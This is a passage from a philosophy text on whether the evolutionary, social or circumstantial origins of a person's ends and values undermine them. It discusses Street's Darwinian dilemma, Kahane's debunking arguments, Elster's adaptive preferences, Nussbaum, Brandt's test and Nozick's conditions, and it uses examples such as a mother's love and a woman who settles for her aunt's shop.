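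This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the reason comes from the feeling alone. It works less well against Scanlon, who can count the wanting as part of the whole experience, so that the two people have different experiences. Sobel would say this repackages the Humean view. Either way, the reason depends on a favourable attitude that the person has *while eating*, and someone can crave a food beforehand without having that attitude when they eat it. Suppose a woman craves salty caramel, knows exactly how it tastes and knows that she won't enjoy a single spoonful. Much like the radio man, she seems to have little reason to act on her craving, except perhaps to make it stop.

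So mere taste supports the Humean only if she picks the right attitude, liking or wanting, as the source of reasons. If she says that *liking* an experience gives a reason, her view is convincing about ice cream and also covers the grass-counter, but she can't say that every want gives a reason, and she has to agree with Quinn about the radio man. If she says that wanting is enough by itself, she has to accept that the radio man has a reason to cross town with his ladder. Copp and Sobel offer some support for this second view. Scanlon allows that just feeling like smelling a rose may give someone a minor reason to do so, and Copp and Sobel think that wanting ice cream is as good a reason to have some. But someone who feels like smelling a rose presumably enjoys the smell, so the case doesn't separate wanting from liking.

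It remains open whether a Humean who relies on liking has made a judgment of worth. The person eating salty caramel hasn't, because she only needs to like it. But a philosopher who says that her liking gives her a reason is saying that the liking counts for something, and Parfit would take this to be a truth about value. Sobel answers that a theory can derive reasons from people's attitudes without requiring them to also favour the theory. That seems right, but Hume wouldn't have needed this answer, because he would have said only that people who like a flavour tend to choose it.

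Realists can accept reasons from taste without giving up much. Kirwin notes that most realists grant that some value comes from a person's own preferences, and that Mark Schroeder builds a Humean account of reasons from this point of agreement. To extend the account beyond taste, a Humean needs to show that more serious ends are like flavours. Sobel's Modest Claim doesn't require this. He grants, for the sake of argument, that people have reasons to be moral and to avoid future agony whatever they care about, and even that they shouldn't waste their lives counting grass. Given these concessions, the grass-counter's pleasure might justify an afternoon in the park, but a realist could still object to his plan of life.

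## A parent's love and whether an end's origin undermines it

A parent's love for her children is a more serious end than a taste for salty caramel. Suppose Helen wants her son and daughter's happiness for its own sake. Then she reads that parents love their children because, over thousands of generations, people who looked after their offspring left more descendants than people who didn't. She believes the explanation, but it troubles her. She had always thought her children's happiness was worth a great deal, and it now seems that she would have thought so even if it weren't.

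Her worry is the beginning of a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives such arguments a simple form:

1. Causal premise: X explains S's belief that p.
2. Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process, meaning one that doesn't track the truth.
3. Conclusion: S's belief that p is unjustified.

The clearest case of a belief undermined by its origin is that of someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Once she realizes where her belief came from, she can't justifiably keep it. But it may still be true, so the argument from its origin doesn't show that it is false.

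The causal premise requires that a belief come from an off-track cause, with no contribution from anything that does track the truth. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. If the disease only drew Marx's attention to the subject, and he then found good reasons for his views, it doesn't discredit them. Debunking therefore works best on beliefs for which people can give no further reasons, such as the belief that pain is bad in itself. Helen's belief that her children matter is probably another.

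But Helen's love is an end, not a belief, so we have to adjust the premises. The first premise carries over easily, because something caused Helen to love her children. Natural selection is presumably a large part of the cause, although strictly it explains why parents in general love their children, not why Helen does.

The second premise is harder to adapt, because a process can fail to track the truth only if its products can be true or false, and Hume seemed right that a basic desire can't be either. So a critic has to find a belief that accompanies Helen's wish for her son to be happy, such as the belief that her children's happiness is worth wanting, or that she has more reason to help them than to help a stranger's children. Kahane accepts this limit, saying that a debunking argument doesn't show that an attitude is unjustified, though it can show that someone is unjustified in believing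 the attitude is justified.

The conclusion is then that Helen has lost her grounds for thinking her love is well placed. This doesn't settle whether she should love her children any less. The argument doesn't apply to her if she is like the baby who simply wants its mother to cuddle it, and has no opinion about whether her children are worth loving.

Parfit thought that even this went too far. He said that an evolutionary explanation of our attitudes to time is neutral, and undermines only one argument for them, that they must be justified because everybody has them. Kahane replies that some beliefs about value are supported only by intuition. If evolution would have produced the intuition in any case, he thinks the belief has lost that support.

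### What natural selection favoured and what Helen wants

Helen may also suspect that her love is "really" for spreading her genes. Yudkowsky argues against this view in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. He compares an evolved trait to a screwdriver. Its designer meant it for turning screws, but a murderer may buy it as a weapon, and a child may find it and use it as a chisel. The designer's purpose was in the designer's head, not in the screwdriver itself.

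Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes the cause of a trait from its shape, its consequences and its meaning. The cause of our taste for sugar is a long history in which people who liked sugar ate it and had children. Its shape is a sensor on the tongue connected to brain circuits that make us want more of the same food. In a rich country, its consequence may be that someone eats too much chocolate, gets fat, goes on fewer dates and has fewer children, whereas the same taste helped her ancestors have more. The meaning of eating chocolate is a matter for the eater and her moral philosophy.

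Helen's love also has a cause and a shape. Its cause is that loving parents had more surviving children. Its shape is her worry when her daughter is late home and her delight when her son learns to swim, neither of which contains a thought about genes. Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that before the twentieth century nobody had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how well a creature's genes spread through itself and its relatives), so people could hardly have been pursuing it.

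The test for telling a means from an end also shows that Helen doesn't want her children's happiness as a means to having descendants. If a doctor told her that neither of them could ever have children, she would be sorry for them, but she would still care whether they were happy.

A study of grief supports both the evolutionary explanation and this point. Crawford, Salter and Jang (1989), in *Human Grief*, asked people to compare how intensely parents would grieve for sons and daughters who died at different ages. Expected grief rose until just before adolescence and then fell, according to *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*. It followed the children's reproductive value (roughly the number of offspring someone of a given age can still expect to have) more closely than their age, and it fitted the reproductive values of the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people in Africa,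 better than those of modern British Columbians.

The participants were judging imaginary deaths, so the study measured the grief people expect parents to feel, not the grief parents actually feel. But if real grief has the same pattern, natural selection probably shaped it. The closer fit with the !Kung figures also suggests that parents aren't calculating how many future grandchildren they have lost, since a Canadian who did that would presumably grieve according to Canadian figures.

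Yudkowsky writes in *The Evolutionary-Cognitive Boundary* that this correlation doesn't disturb him, but that he would be very disturbed to learn that parents don't grieve for a child they believe to be sterile. That would show that parents want descendants, whereas the correlation shows only why they came to want what they do.

An effect needn't resemble its cause, so a process without any kindness in it can produce a kind person, and she is no less kind for that. The same applies to Helen, who might still feel that a brutal process has tainted her love. Yudkowsky begins another essay, *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, by asking how a mindless universe without love could produce minds that love. He calls natural selection cruel and stupid, and notes that it rewards having *more* children than others, not just having children.

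All this shows that Helen's love is her own and not a disguised wish for something else, but it doesn't show that she is right about how much her children matter. If she thinks their happiness would be worth promoting even if no one, including her, cared about it, she has a belief about value that might be false, and she can reasonably ask how she came to have it.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

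In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) turns this worry into an argument against realism about value. She first claims that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to do what will keep them alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should help those who have helped them. They could have thought the opposite, but a creature that took kinship as a reason to attack someone would have left few descendants.

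On Street's account, selection acted on simple tendencies, like the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, rather than directly on these judgments. Those tendencies then influenced what people came to believe on reflection. If we had evolved more like lions, men might have felt that killing another man's infants was called for, and our considered views about infanticide would probably have been different. Street admits that such evolutionary accounts are speculative, and says her argument is about what follows if they are roughly right.

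She then asks how these evolutionary pressures relate to the truths about value that realists believe in. A realist can say either that the two are unrelated or that they are related.

If evolution's influence on our values is unrelated to what is actually valuable, our values could be right only by extraordinary luck, as if we had set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. A realist may object that people have also reflected on their values and could have corrected them. Street answers that we can assess a value only by relying on other values, so if evolution distorted nearly all of them, the values we use to judge the others are probably distorted too.

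If the two are related, the obvious suggestion is that our ancestors did better because they could recognize what they had reason to do. Parfit suggested to Street that evolution may have selected us for responding to reasons, as it selected cheetahs for speed. Street calls this the tracking account and notes that it is a scientific hypothesis that competes with another, the "adaptive link" account. On that account, valuing something connects a situation with a useful response, much as a reflex makes us pull a hand away from a hot surface.

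| What needs explaining | Tracking account | Adaptive link account |
|---|---|---|
| Parents think they should care for their children | It is true, and recognizing it was useful | Parents who thought so cared for their children, and more of the children survived |
| People tend to favour their own group over outsiders | No good explanation, if this favouritism is unjustified | The favoured people were often relatives, or likely to return help |
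| Nobody thinks that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it | It isn't a reason | Screaming at purple things would have been useless |

The adaptive link account explains more than the tracking account, and does so without appealing to truths about value. Defenders of the tracking account also need to explain why recognizing those truths would have helped anyone survive. A creature that doesn't notice a fire gets burned, but failing to recognize a truth about what parents owe their children doesn't injure anyone in that way. So Street thinks realists must choose between an incredible coincidence and a bad scientific hypothesis.

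She avoids this problem by giving up realism. On her attitude-dependent view, what is worth wanting for Helen depends on which of Helen's values would survive scrutiny in light of her other values. Evolution gave Helen many of her initial values, and her love for her children easily survives this scrutiny, so it is no coincidence that what she has reason to want resembles what evolution led her to want. Helen can still be wrong about a value, for example if she thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment but would drop this view after comparing it with everything else she cares about. But a value's evolutionary history doesn't count against it, just as Indy's odd history doesn't count against his calm on Tuesdays.

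So the origin of Helen's love threatens it only if she takes her love to be a response to value that doesn't depend on anybody's attitudes. Kahane reaches the same conclusion from the form of the argument. If there is no independent truth for our basic values to track, we can't object that evolution failed to track it. He notes that this makes debunking arguments odd. Helen could read the whole evolutionary literature without having to reconsider anything, and then have reason to doubt that her children are important because a philosopher persuaded her of realism.

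Helen may not find Street's answer comforting, since she may feel that her children matter regardless of what she cares about. Street allows that someone can come to value a thing because she recognizes its worth, but holds that the standards of worth ultimately depend on people's attitudes. A parent who wants worth that doesn't depend on attitudes has to consider whether realists can answer the dilemma.

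### How realists reply

Some realists defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it are flawed and that the tracking relation is less implausible than most people assume.

Another reply is that our grasp of value is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. Some of us are good at astrophysics, though nobody thinks natural selection favoured our ancestors for that ability. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that explaining a mathematician's beliefs only by their biological and social causes would leave out her understanding of the proofs. A purely causal account of moral beliefs might leave out moral insight in the same way.

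Street replies that an ability to detect truths about value would have to be highly specialized, and that highly specialized things, like eyes, don't arise by accident. A realist can deny that the ability is specialized, since general reasoning works on many subjects. Reasoning can help Helen see that she is treating her son more generously than her daughter, but the comparison with mathematics is weakest when someone asks why either child's happiness matters. A mathematician can prove that there are infinitely many primes, but Helen has no proof to offer in answer to that question.

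Other realists, including David Enoch, try to explain why our values match the truth without saying that evolution tracked the truth. Evolution led our ancestors to value whatever promoted survival, because those who did so survived. If survival is usually good, independently of what anyone values, then their values would have been roughly correct even though nobody ever detected a truth about value.

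But we have to assume that survival is good, and evolution would have made us think so whether or not it was true. Street makes this objection to realists who rely on their existing values to work out which natural facts are evaluative. A realist can answer that we also rely on our eyes to check whether our eyes are reliable. That is a fair answer to someone who demands a proof that assumes nothing. But the best explanation of how we came to have reliable eyes refers to the things we see, whereas the best explanation of Helen's love doesn't refer to her children's worth. The realist's position is consistent, but the evolutionary explanation doesn't support it.

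Realists often do better by starting with pain, which seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street answers much as Sobel did about enjoyment. If pain is just a sensation, someone could enjoy it, and he would then seem to have no reason to stop it. If pain is by definition something the person feeling it is inclined to avoid, its badness depends on an attitude. Parfit, who held that such dislikes give us reasons, could have accepted the second option and added that they do so whatever we *believe* about reasons. A realist like this can say that pain is bad for Helen's son because he hates it, and that this gives everyone some reason to help him. But this doesn't explain why Helen should care more about his pain than about another boy's.

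T. M. Scanlon's version of realism may avoid the dilemma. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that his realism succeeds without any tracking relation, partly because he thinks each subject, such as mathematics or ethics, has its own standards of truth. But the paper also argues that his view faces another version of the Darwinian dilemma.

### Two communities with different words for "good"

A recent exchange concerns realists who think that facts about value are ordinary natural facts. On some versions of this view, which natural facts the word "good" picks out depends on what its users care about. Street imagines two communities whose words for "good" pick out different things. Helen's community might use "good" for a pattern of life in which parents put their own children first, while the other, which evolved to be more like ants, might use it for one in which every adult cares equally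 for every child. Street says that neither community can accuse the other of a mistake, and concludes that such a view isn't really realism.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, reports a reply from Timothy Williamson's 2025 book. Williamson asks why the lack of disagreement should show that the two communities aren't both stating truths that are independent of anyone's mind. Only the choice of word depends on the communities, as with every word. Clarke-Doane thinks this is correct but doesn't help anybody decide what to do.

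To see why, suppose that Helen can save either her son or two children of strangers from a river, and knows all about both communities. She ought to save her son, but she also "ought-twin" to save the other two, to use Clarke-Doane's name for a second property. Both statements are true, and she still has to choose. It doesn't help to tell her that she ought to do what she *ought* to do, because she also ought-twin to do what she ought-twin to do.

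Williamson suggests that one community's word may pick out a more natural category than the other's. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's foods happen to share a chemical element. Nobody would infer that this community has better taste. A realist could also say that knowing what one ought to do is the same as settling what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that if "settling" names a relation between facts, that relation will have a counterpart too, and if it means making a commitment, then something other than knowledge has answered the question.

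Williamson's reply protects the mind-independent truths from Street's argument, but we can no longer use those truths to show that people with other ends are mistaken. Helen is right in her sense of "good" and the ant-like parents are right in theirs, which is close to what the attitude-dependent view already implied. Clarke-Doane's argument doesn't favour Street, however, because he directs it at every theory on which judgments about what we ought to do state facts. Even if Helen knew which of her values would survive reflection, she would still face the same choice at the river.

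### Where the debunking stops

Critics also object that the Darwinian dilemma proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common form of this objection. If the dilemma refutes realism about reasons for action, it seems to refute realism about reasons for belief too, since evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as evidence. But it seems crazy to say that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street says in a note that she thinks her argument does extend to reasons for belief. Anyone who finds that result incredible has some reason to think the argument goes wrong, even if they can't say where.

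The same difficulty arises in ethics for people who want to debunk some values and keep others. The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene use evolution to argue against the common view that it is worse to push a man in front of a runaway trolley than to divert the trolley so that it kills him, when either act would save five people. Greene suggests that we recoil from pushing because hand-to-hand violence is very old, and our ancestors evolved a strong response to it. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a method of killing was available a million years ago. Greene also suggests that we neglect starving children far away because our ancestors never had to deal with distant people. He doubts that we can accept this explanation and still think our neglect is justified.

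Kahane shows that an egoist can use the same argument in reverse. Evolution also explains why we feel for anyone at all, so the egoist can ask why he should make sacrifices for other people just because of an evolutionary accident. But he would then have to question his concern for himself too, because evolution explains that just as easily.

Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later argued that evolution undermines self-interest and special concern for one's own family, but can't undermine impartial benevolence, because caring equally about everyone wouldn't have helped our ancestors to reproduce. This would make Helen's love suspect, but not a charity's concern for all children. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, replies that their argument also undermines the conviction that suffering is bad, which evolution explains at least as well. He argues that if they can defend that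 conviction, their case against partiality fails.

His earlier paper gives a simpler illustration. A man wants to count all the blades of grass in his backyard, and someone objects that his own grass isn't special, so he should count the grass everywhere. If counting the grass in one yard is pointless, so is counting it everywhere. Similarly, if evolution discredits Helen's concern for her own two children, she can't justify that concern by extending it to all children. Singer can answer that he arrives at impartiality by recognizing through reason that nobody's good counts for more than anyone else's, not by extending family love. Even so, he needs an account of what is good for people, and Kahane thinks our beliefs about pleasure and pain are among the easiest to debunk.

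Kahane allows that evolution may have influenced some of our values much more than others, and that we might then lower our confidence in each value in proportion to that influence. But he expects very few values to escape this doubt, and he guesses that those that did would be closer to Nietzsche's views than to Singer's. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that anyone who has to decide which values artificial intelligence systems should have also faces these difficulties.

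Selective debunkers seem to choose their targets by some standard other than origin. Singer rejects the belief that pushing someone in front of a trolley is worse than diverting the trolley into someone, but he keeps the belief that pain is bad, although evolution plausibly explains both. Presumably this is because, on reflection, pain still seems bad to him and the difference between pushing and diverting doesn't seem important. That may be a good reason, but it doesn't depend on evolutionary theory.

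### Stanovich on genes' goals and persons' goals

The psychologist Keith Stanovich, by contrast, argues in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) that people should resist wants that serve their genes at their own expense. He says that what spreads a person's genes is usually good for the person too, but not always. Talk of genes' goals is a metaphor, but the conflict is real. A strong appetite for sugar and fat helped our ancestors survive famines, and it now gives many people heart disease.

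What this advice implies for Helen's love depends on what her good includes. She gives up sleep, money and most of her free time for her children, and she would give a kidney to either of them. If her good is only her own comfort and health, her love benefits her genes but harms her, and she should resist it. But if her good includes whatever she cares about most after thinking it over, her children's happiness is part of it. She should then act on her love and resist her craving for cigarettes, which may keep her from seeing her children grow up.

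Stanovich's own method supports the second reading. He asks people to examine their wants against their other wants, and borrows the image of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, one plank at a time, because they have no dry dock. This is close to Bruckner's test and to Street's idea of scrutiny. On this method, a want's evolutionary origin doesn't settle whether to resist it. At most, the origin is a reason to examine the want, since one that evolved in very different conditions is more likely to conflict with the rest of what people care about now.

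### Family honour and convictions owed to upbringing

Street remarks that her dilemma isn't specific to evolution. Any cause would raise it if that cause had influenced our values widely enough and a good explanation of the influence didn't mention truths about value. Upbringing is an obvious candidate. Suppose Leo grew up in a family that cared a great deal about its good name. His parents praised him when his behavior reflected well on the family and were cold to him when it didn't. Now forty, he is using his savings to repay a dead uncle's debts. The law doesn't require this, but he can't bear anyone saying that his family doesn't pay what it owes.

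A friend may tell Leo that he wants this only because of how his parents raised him. Singer similarly suggests that we think as we do about abortion and suicide because Christianity dominated our society for two thousand years. Kahane points out that Nietzsche would have said the same of Singer's utilitarianism. The friend's remark also applies to her own views, because somebody raised her too, perhaps to think that people should spend their money on themselves and their children.

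Unlike natural selection, Leo's parents could think about what they were teaching him, and if there are truths about what is worth wanting, they might have known some. People also learn chemistry from their elders, and nobody takes that as a reason to doubt it. To debunk Leo's end, the friend has to show that his parents would have taught him to value honour whether or not it was worth valuing, which requires some knowledge of the family.

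G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher who grew up in a communist family in Montreal and remained a socialist, described a harder puzzle in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). As a philosophy student at Oxford, he came to accept a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and those that are true because of how the world is. Most people of his generation who studied at Harvard rejected it. Cohen thought he had good reasons for accepting the distinction, but he also thought that if he had gone to Harvard, he would have rejected it and believed he had good reasons for that. He also imagined twin sisters raised by different families, one as a Presbyterian and one as a Catholic. Each knows the other's arguments and can answer them. Cohen thought it should become harder for each sister to keep her faith when she realizes that she would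 have had the other's if they had changed places. Yet he didn't think people could simply give up every conviction of this kind, and he didn't claim to have solved the puzzle.

The puzzle doesn't arise merely because someone would have believed otherwise in other circumstances. Kahane observes that Einstein might never have come to believe the theory of relativity if he had had more musical talent. This is no objection to the theory, because a more musical Einstein wouldn't have known the evidence. Cohen's sisters do face the puzzle, because each has heard everything the other has, and neither can point to anything her sister has missed except the truth of her own religion.

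Leo might have a twin brother, Max, who was adopted by another family, values independence and would never pay a dead man's debts. If Leo is a realist who thinks that honour is worth more than independence for anyone, he faces Cohen's puzzle in full. He has to think that he was lucky in his parents, and Max can think the same about his own. But if Leo only cares more about honour, the brothers don't contradict each other. Each can admit that he would have had the other's ends if he had grown up in the other's home, just as he would have had the other's accent, without giving anything up. A Humean or an attitude-dependent theorist can therefore accept everything Cohen noticed about upbringing without doubting Leo's end.

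Even on these views, learning where an end came from sometimes gives a person reason to change it, usually by exposing a false belief. Suppose Leo's concern for honour includes a lifelong grudge against a neighbouring family, because his grandfather told him that the neighbours had cheated Leo's family out of its land. Then Leo finds the deed of sale, which shows that his grandfather sold the land for a fair price. He has reason to drop the grudge because it rested on a false story, which makes it mistaken in the sense used earlier.

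Learning an end's origin can also show someone that he has been treating a means as an end. Leo's great-grandparents may have protected their reputation because shopkeepers gave credit only to families who paid. If Leo also cares about his reputation mainly because he vaguely expects ruin without it, he may care less once he remembers that he has a salary and a bank account. If he still cares just as much, he has learned only how the family's custom began.

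Helen's love could mislead her in a similar way. Kahane mentions a doting mother who believes that whatever her son does is admirable, and would have believed it had he done the opposite. If Helen thinks her son's painting deserved first prize, she should ask whether she would have thought so of any painting of his. Her love is an off-track influence on her opinion of the painting, and once she sees this she should trust the judges more than herself. This doesn't give her a reason to love him less, because she didn't come to love him by judging his paintings.

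Some people also trust an end because of a belief about its origin. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought we should trust the convictions we have naturally, before anyone teaches us, and as Kahane notes, this makes sense if a good and all-knowing God designed our minds. A mother who was sure of her love's importance only because she thought God had put it there would lose that certainty if she accepted a purely evolutionary account of it. A want that someone has scaled back to fit what she can get is another kind of case, because her lack of options caused it. But if Leo checks the family stories, remembers his salary and still wants to repay his uncle's creditors, his friend needs an objection to the plan other than where he got it.

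## The fox and the grapes and preferences shaped by circumstance

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and walks away saying they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster made the fox a standard example in the theory of rationality. In *Sour grapes* (1982), he uses "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people have adjusted to what they can get, as the fox does. Leo learned to care about honour from parents who may have known something about it, whereas the fox lost interest in the grapes because they were out of reach, which has no bearing on how they taste.

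The fox in the fable also has a false belief, since the grapes aren't sour, and a Humean can criticize him for that. But he could have stopped wanting the grapes without forming any opinion about their taste. He would then be making no mistake about the world and have nothing to be disappointed about.

Elster criticizes this second fox without saying what it should want, as part of what he calls a broad theory of rationality. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, explains that Elster's thin theory uses the economist's usual materials, a person's preferences and options, while the broad theory also assesses the beliefs and preferences themselves. Mongin adds that Elster normally starts from the thin theory and departs from it as little as he can.

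### How the preference formed

Suppose Rosa wants to study architecture, but her family can't pay for it. Two years later she is working in her aunt's hardware shop, and she says sincerely that she would rather do this than be an architect.

Perhaps the disappointment hurt and the wish faded without her noticing, in which case her preference is adaptive. Or perhaps she saw that longing for architecture was making her miserable, so she gave away her design magazines and tried to take an interest in the customers. Elster calls this character planning, and Stoics and Buddhists have long recommended versions of it. Or she might have spent a summer in an architect's office and lost interest because she learned that the job was mostly correspondence.

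A late scholarship offer would help to tell these histories apart. If Rosa learned about the drains, she will probably turn it down, because she still knows what she learned. If her preference was adaptive, the old wish is likely to come back once she can act on it. Elster also thought that adaptation tends to make the unavailable option look worse, while character planning tends to make the available one look better. Character planning is harder to detect from the outside, because a successful planner may or may not want to reconsider.

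Rosa prefers the shop to architecture in every version, but Elster objects only when a process she doesn't know about has adjusted her wants to fit her options. His objection is therefore to how she came to want the shop, not to what she wants. The nearest comparison is wishful thinking. A shopkeeper who believes that trade will recover because he can't face the alternative may turn out to be right, but he isn't justified in being so sure.

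The comparison with wishful thinking is of limited help, because wishful thinking is a bad way of finding out the truth, and a Humean denies that there is a truth about what to want. Rosa's ignorance of what was shaping her preference can't by itself be the fault either. Natural selection shaped Helen's love for her children without her knowledge, and Ash likes ice cream without knowing what causes the liking, but neither preference is irrational for that reason.

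There may still be a difference between Rosa and Helen. Helen can read about the evolution of parental love and go on loving her children. Adaptation may work only while Rosa is unaware of it, since it would be hard for her to think "I prefer the shop because I couldn't afford the university" and still feel the same way. If so, she hasn't decided on the preference herself, and she would have trouble doing so if she knew its cause. But some people say such things about themselves cheerfully. If Rosa can, the objection no longer applies, even though her preference has the same history.

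Luc Bovens argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that the fault in sour grapes is that the new preference doesn't fit with the person's others, whereas character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences. If Rosa's preference is adaptive, for example, she may still spend her Sundays sketching houses and tell her younger cousin that designing buildings is the best job in the world. Her preference has changed, but she still admires everything she used to admire about architecture. If she had changed her preference through character planning, she would have worked on changing that admiration too.

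A Humean can accept this criticism, because it doesn't require an opinion about shops or buildings. But in another ten years Rosa may lose interest in sketching too, and then nothing will clash with her preference for the shop. She would have become more coherent by adapting more thoroughly, and few people who worry about the fox would count that as an improvement.

Utilitarianism is the view that we should bring about as much welfare as possible, and Elster was mainly criticizing the versions that measure welfare by whether people get what they want. He points out that by this measure the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. Similarly, an official with one scholarship to award might pass over Rosa because she would rather stay in the shop. But she prefers the shop only because she expected officials to pass her over, so her preference can hardly justify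 their doing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people hold that well-being consists in satisfying just any preference, and Elster's example is a good reason to reject that view. It shows that Rosa's preference is poor evidence of what she is owed, but not that she is irrational to have it.

### Nussbaum, Bruckner and Khader

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applies the idea of adaptive preferences to people in serious deprivation. One of her examples is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala for decades. The kiln didn't promote women and paid them less than men for heavy work, but Jayamma didn't protest because she accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum argues that a government that asked only whether such women were satisfied would leave their situation unchanged.

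This complaint differs from Elster's. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* says that adaptation takes several forms and that Elster described only one, an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. Jayamma may never have wanted equal pay, in which case she had no such pain to escape. Nussbaum objects to Jayamma's acceptance because what she accepts is bad. To decide which contented people have too little, Nussbaum uses a list of things that every human life should have room for, including health, bodily safety and control over one's work and surroundings. This is openly a judgment about ends, and anyone who rejects the list can reject her verdict.

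Bruckner, who assessed preferences by their effects on a person's more important preferences, defends many adaptive preferences against philosophers who dismiss them as sour grapes. He thinks they can be fully rational and worth pursuing, and he judges which ones are good by whether the person endorses them on reflection. If Rosa considers her preference for the shop and how she came by it, and still endorses it, she has no reason to give it up. This seems right about much of ordinary life. Most people have settled for a job, a town or a partner that wasn't their first choice, and many would not now trade it for what they first wanted.

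It is less comfortable to say the same about Jayamma. Nussbaum could reply that someone who grew up believing that women deserve less will use that belief when she appraises her preferences, so her approval shows only how far she has adapted. But circumstances shape everyone's approval, including Nussbaum's approval of her own list. If that were enough to discount it, no one's approval would count, so a critic needs some way of saying which circumstances are bad. Nussbaum can say that Jayamma's were bad because they lacked things that people need, while Bruckner has to ask Jayamma herself.

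Serene Khader, who has written on adaptive preferences and development policy, worries that the label "adaptive preference" is disrespectful because it encourages aid workers to treat poor women as unable to think for themselves, when often they have thought carefully. A woman may put up with an unfair wage because complaining would lose her the job, or defer to her husband's family because they will house her children. She is choosing the best means available, and her ends may be the same as anyone's. An aid worker can't tell from watching her work whether she has come to prefer the unfair wage or merely accepts it, but could learn more by asking what she would choose if her employer offered equal pay at no risk.

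Khader still thinks that some preferences are bad for the people who have them, so she doesn't conclude that outsiders should accept whatever people say they want. She judges preferences by whether they fit with basic human flourishing, but she wants the people concerned to help work out what flourishing is. She also doesn't assume that a preference for something harmful shows a defect in the person's reasoning. So someone can agree with Nussbaum that Jayamma ought to have more than she asks for, without making any of the three charges of irrationality against her.

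### Brandt's test

Other philosophers have looked for a way to criticize preferences without ranking ends. Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, proposed the best-known test in 1979. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, in a process Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would not. Nobody may praise, blame, reward or hypnotize the person during the process, because Brandt wanted any change in desire to come from the facts alone.

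Suppose Viktor, a retired engineer with a good pension, went hungry as a boy and now can't pass a supermarket without buying tins. He has about four hundred of them in the spare room. For months, every time he reaches for another, he pictures that room, the expired food he threw away in March, and the shop, which opens every day and is five minutes from his door. As a boy he learned to connect a gap on the shelf with hunger, and the connection weakens each time he notices a gap and remembers that no hunger will follow. Eventually he wants only a week's supply. By Brandt's test, his desire to hoard was irrational. Brandt gave early deprivation as one source of such desires.

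Viktor never had a false belief about the shop. He always knew when it opened, but knowing this hadn't affected what he wanted. So Brandt can criticize a want that doesn't rest on a false belief, and his criticism seems fair.

Rosa's preference for the shop might pass Brandt's test. Suppose she sits in on lectures at the university, talks to architects who love their work and imagines herself as an architect at forty. She looks into the shop just as thoroughly, including the January stocktaking. If she still prefers the shop after doing this many times, her preference is rational by Brandt's test, even if it began as sour grapes. He judges a desire by whether it survives this kind of reflection, not by its origin. The ideally coherent Caligula would also pass, because picturing his victims' suffering more vividly only makes him look forward to it more.

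Brandt's procedure doesn't judge which ends are good, but he makes such a judgment when he calls a desire that doesn't survive it "irrational". Vivid attention can weaken a desire without showing anything wrong with it. An official might stay honest partly because he never lets himself dwell on what a bribe would buy. If he pictured the boat, the house and his children's school fees every evening for a year, he might stop caring about honesty. Like Viktor, he would have learned no new facts. Brandt has to call the official's desire to be honest irrational, or explain why this exposure doesn't count.

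He could say that the official must also picture the people whom corruption harms. But the result is the same if those pictures don't move the official and the thought of the boat does. Most of us think that Viktor has changed for the better and the official for the worse, because we value honesty more than hoarding. If we call only Viktor's original desire irrational, we are relying on that ranking as well as on the test.

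### Nozick and the preconditions of choice

In 1993, Robert Nozick proposed a longer list of twenty-three conditions on rational preferences. Some require coherence. Others bear more directly on ends, because Nozick thought that a rational person will prefer, other things being equal, to have whatever she needs to make choices at all, such as being alive. On this view, it is irrational to prefer death for no reason. The condition doesn't apply to someone in unbearable pain, because she has a reason.

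A Humean may accept this condition because dead people can't pursue their other ends. Rosa wants to run the shop, see her cousin graduate and visit Lisbon, and she has to be alive to do any of these things. Understood this way, the condition is a rule about means, and it has exceptions. Suppose a man's only preference is to be dead. His death would frustrate none of his ends, so if he is irrational, it can't be for that reason.

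To criticize this man, Nozick would have to say that being able to choose is worth preferring even for someone who has nothing he wants to choose. That is a judgment about an end, though it is easily mistaken for a remark about what choosing involves. A chooser must be alive, but it doesn't follow that he should want to remain a chooser.

The phrase "other things being equal" also weakens the condition. Someone who joins a religious order and vows to obey her superior gives up many of her future choices, but she can say that she values humility more. Unless someone decides which answers of this kind are good ones, the condition rules out very few preferences that people actually have. The same problem arises over what counts as a precondition of choice. Being alive certainly does. If literacy, decent health and freedom from fear do too, the condition begins to resemble Nussbaum's list and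 could be used to criticize Jayamma's acceptance of her lot, but extending it that far requires deciding what a human life should contain.

### Carlsmith on which self has authority

Brandt's test appeals to idealised preferences. Defenders of the attitude-dependent view do the same when they ask what a person would want after calm, well-informed reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds this approach attractive, but he asks which idealised version of a person has the authority to correct her, and why.

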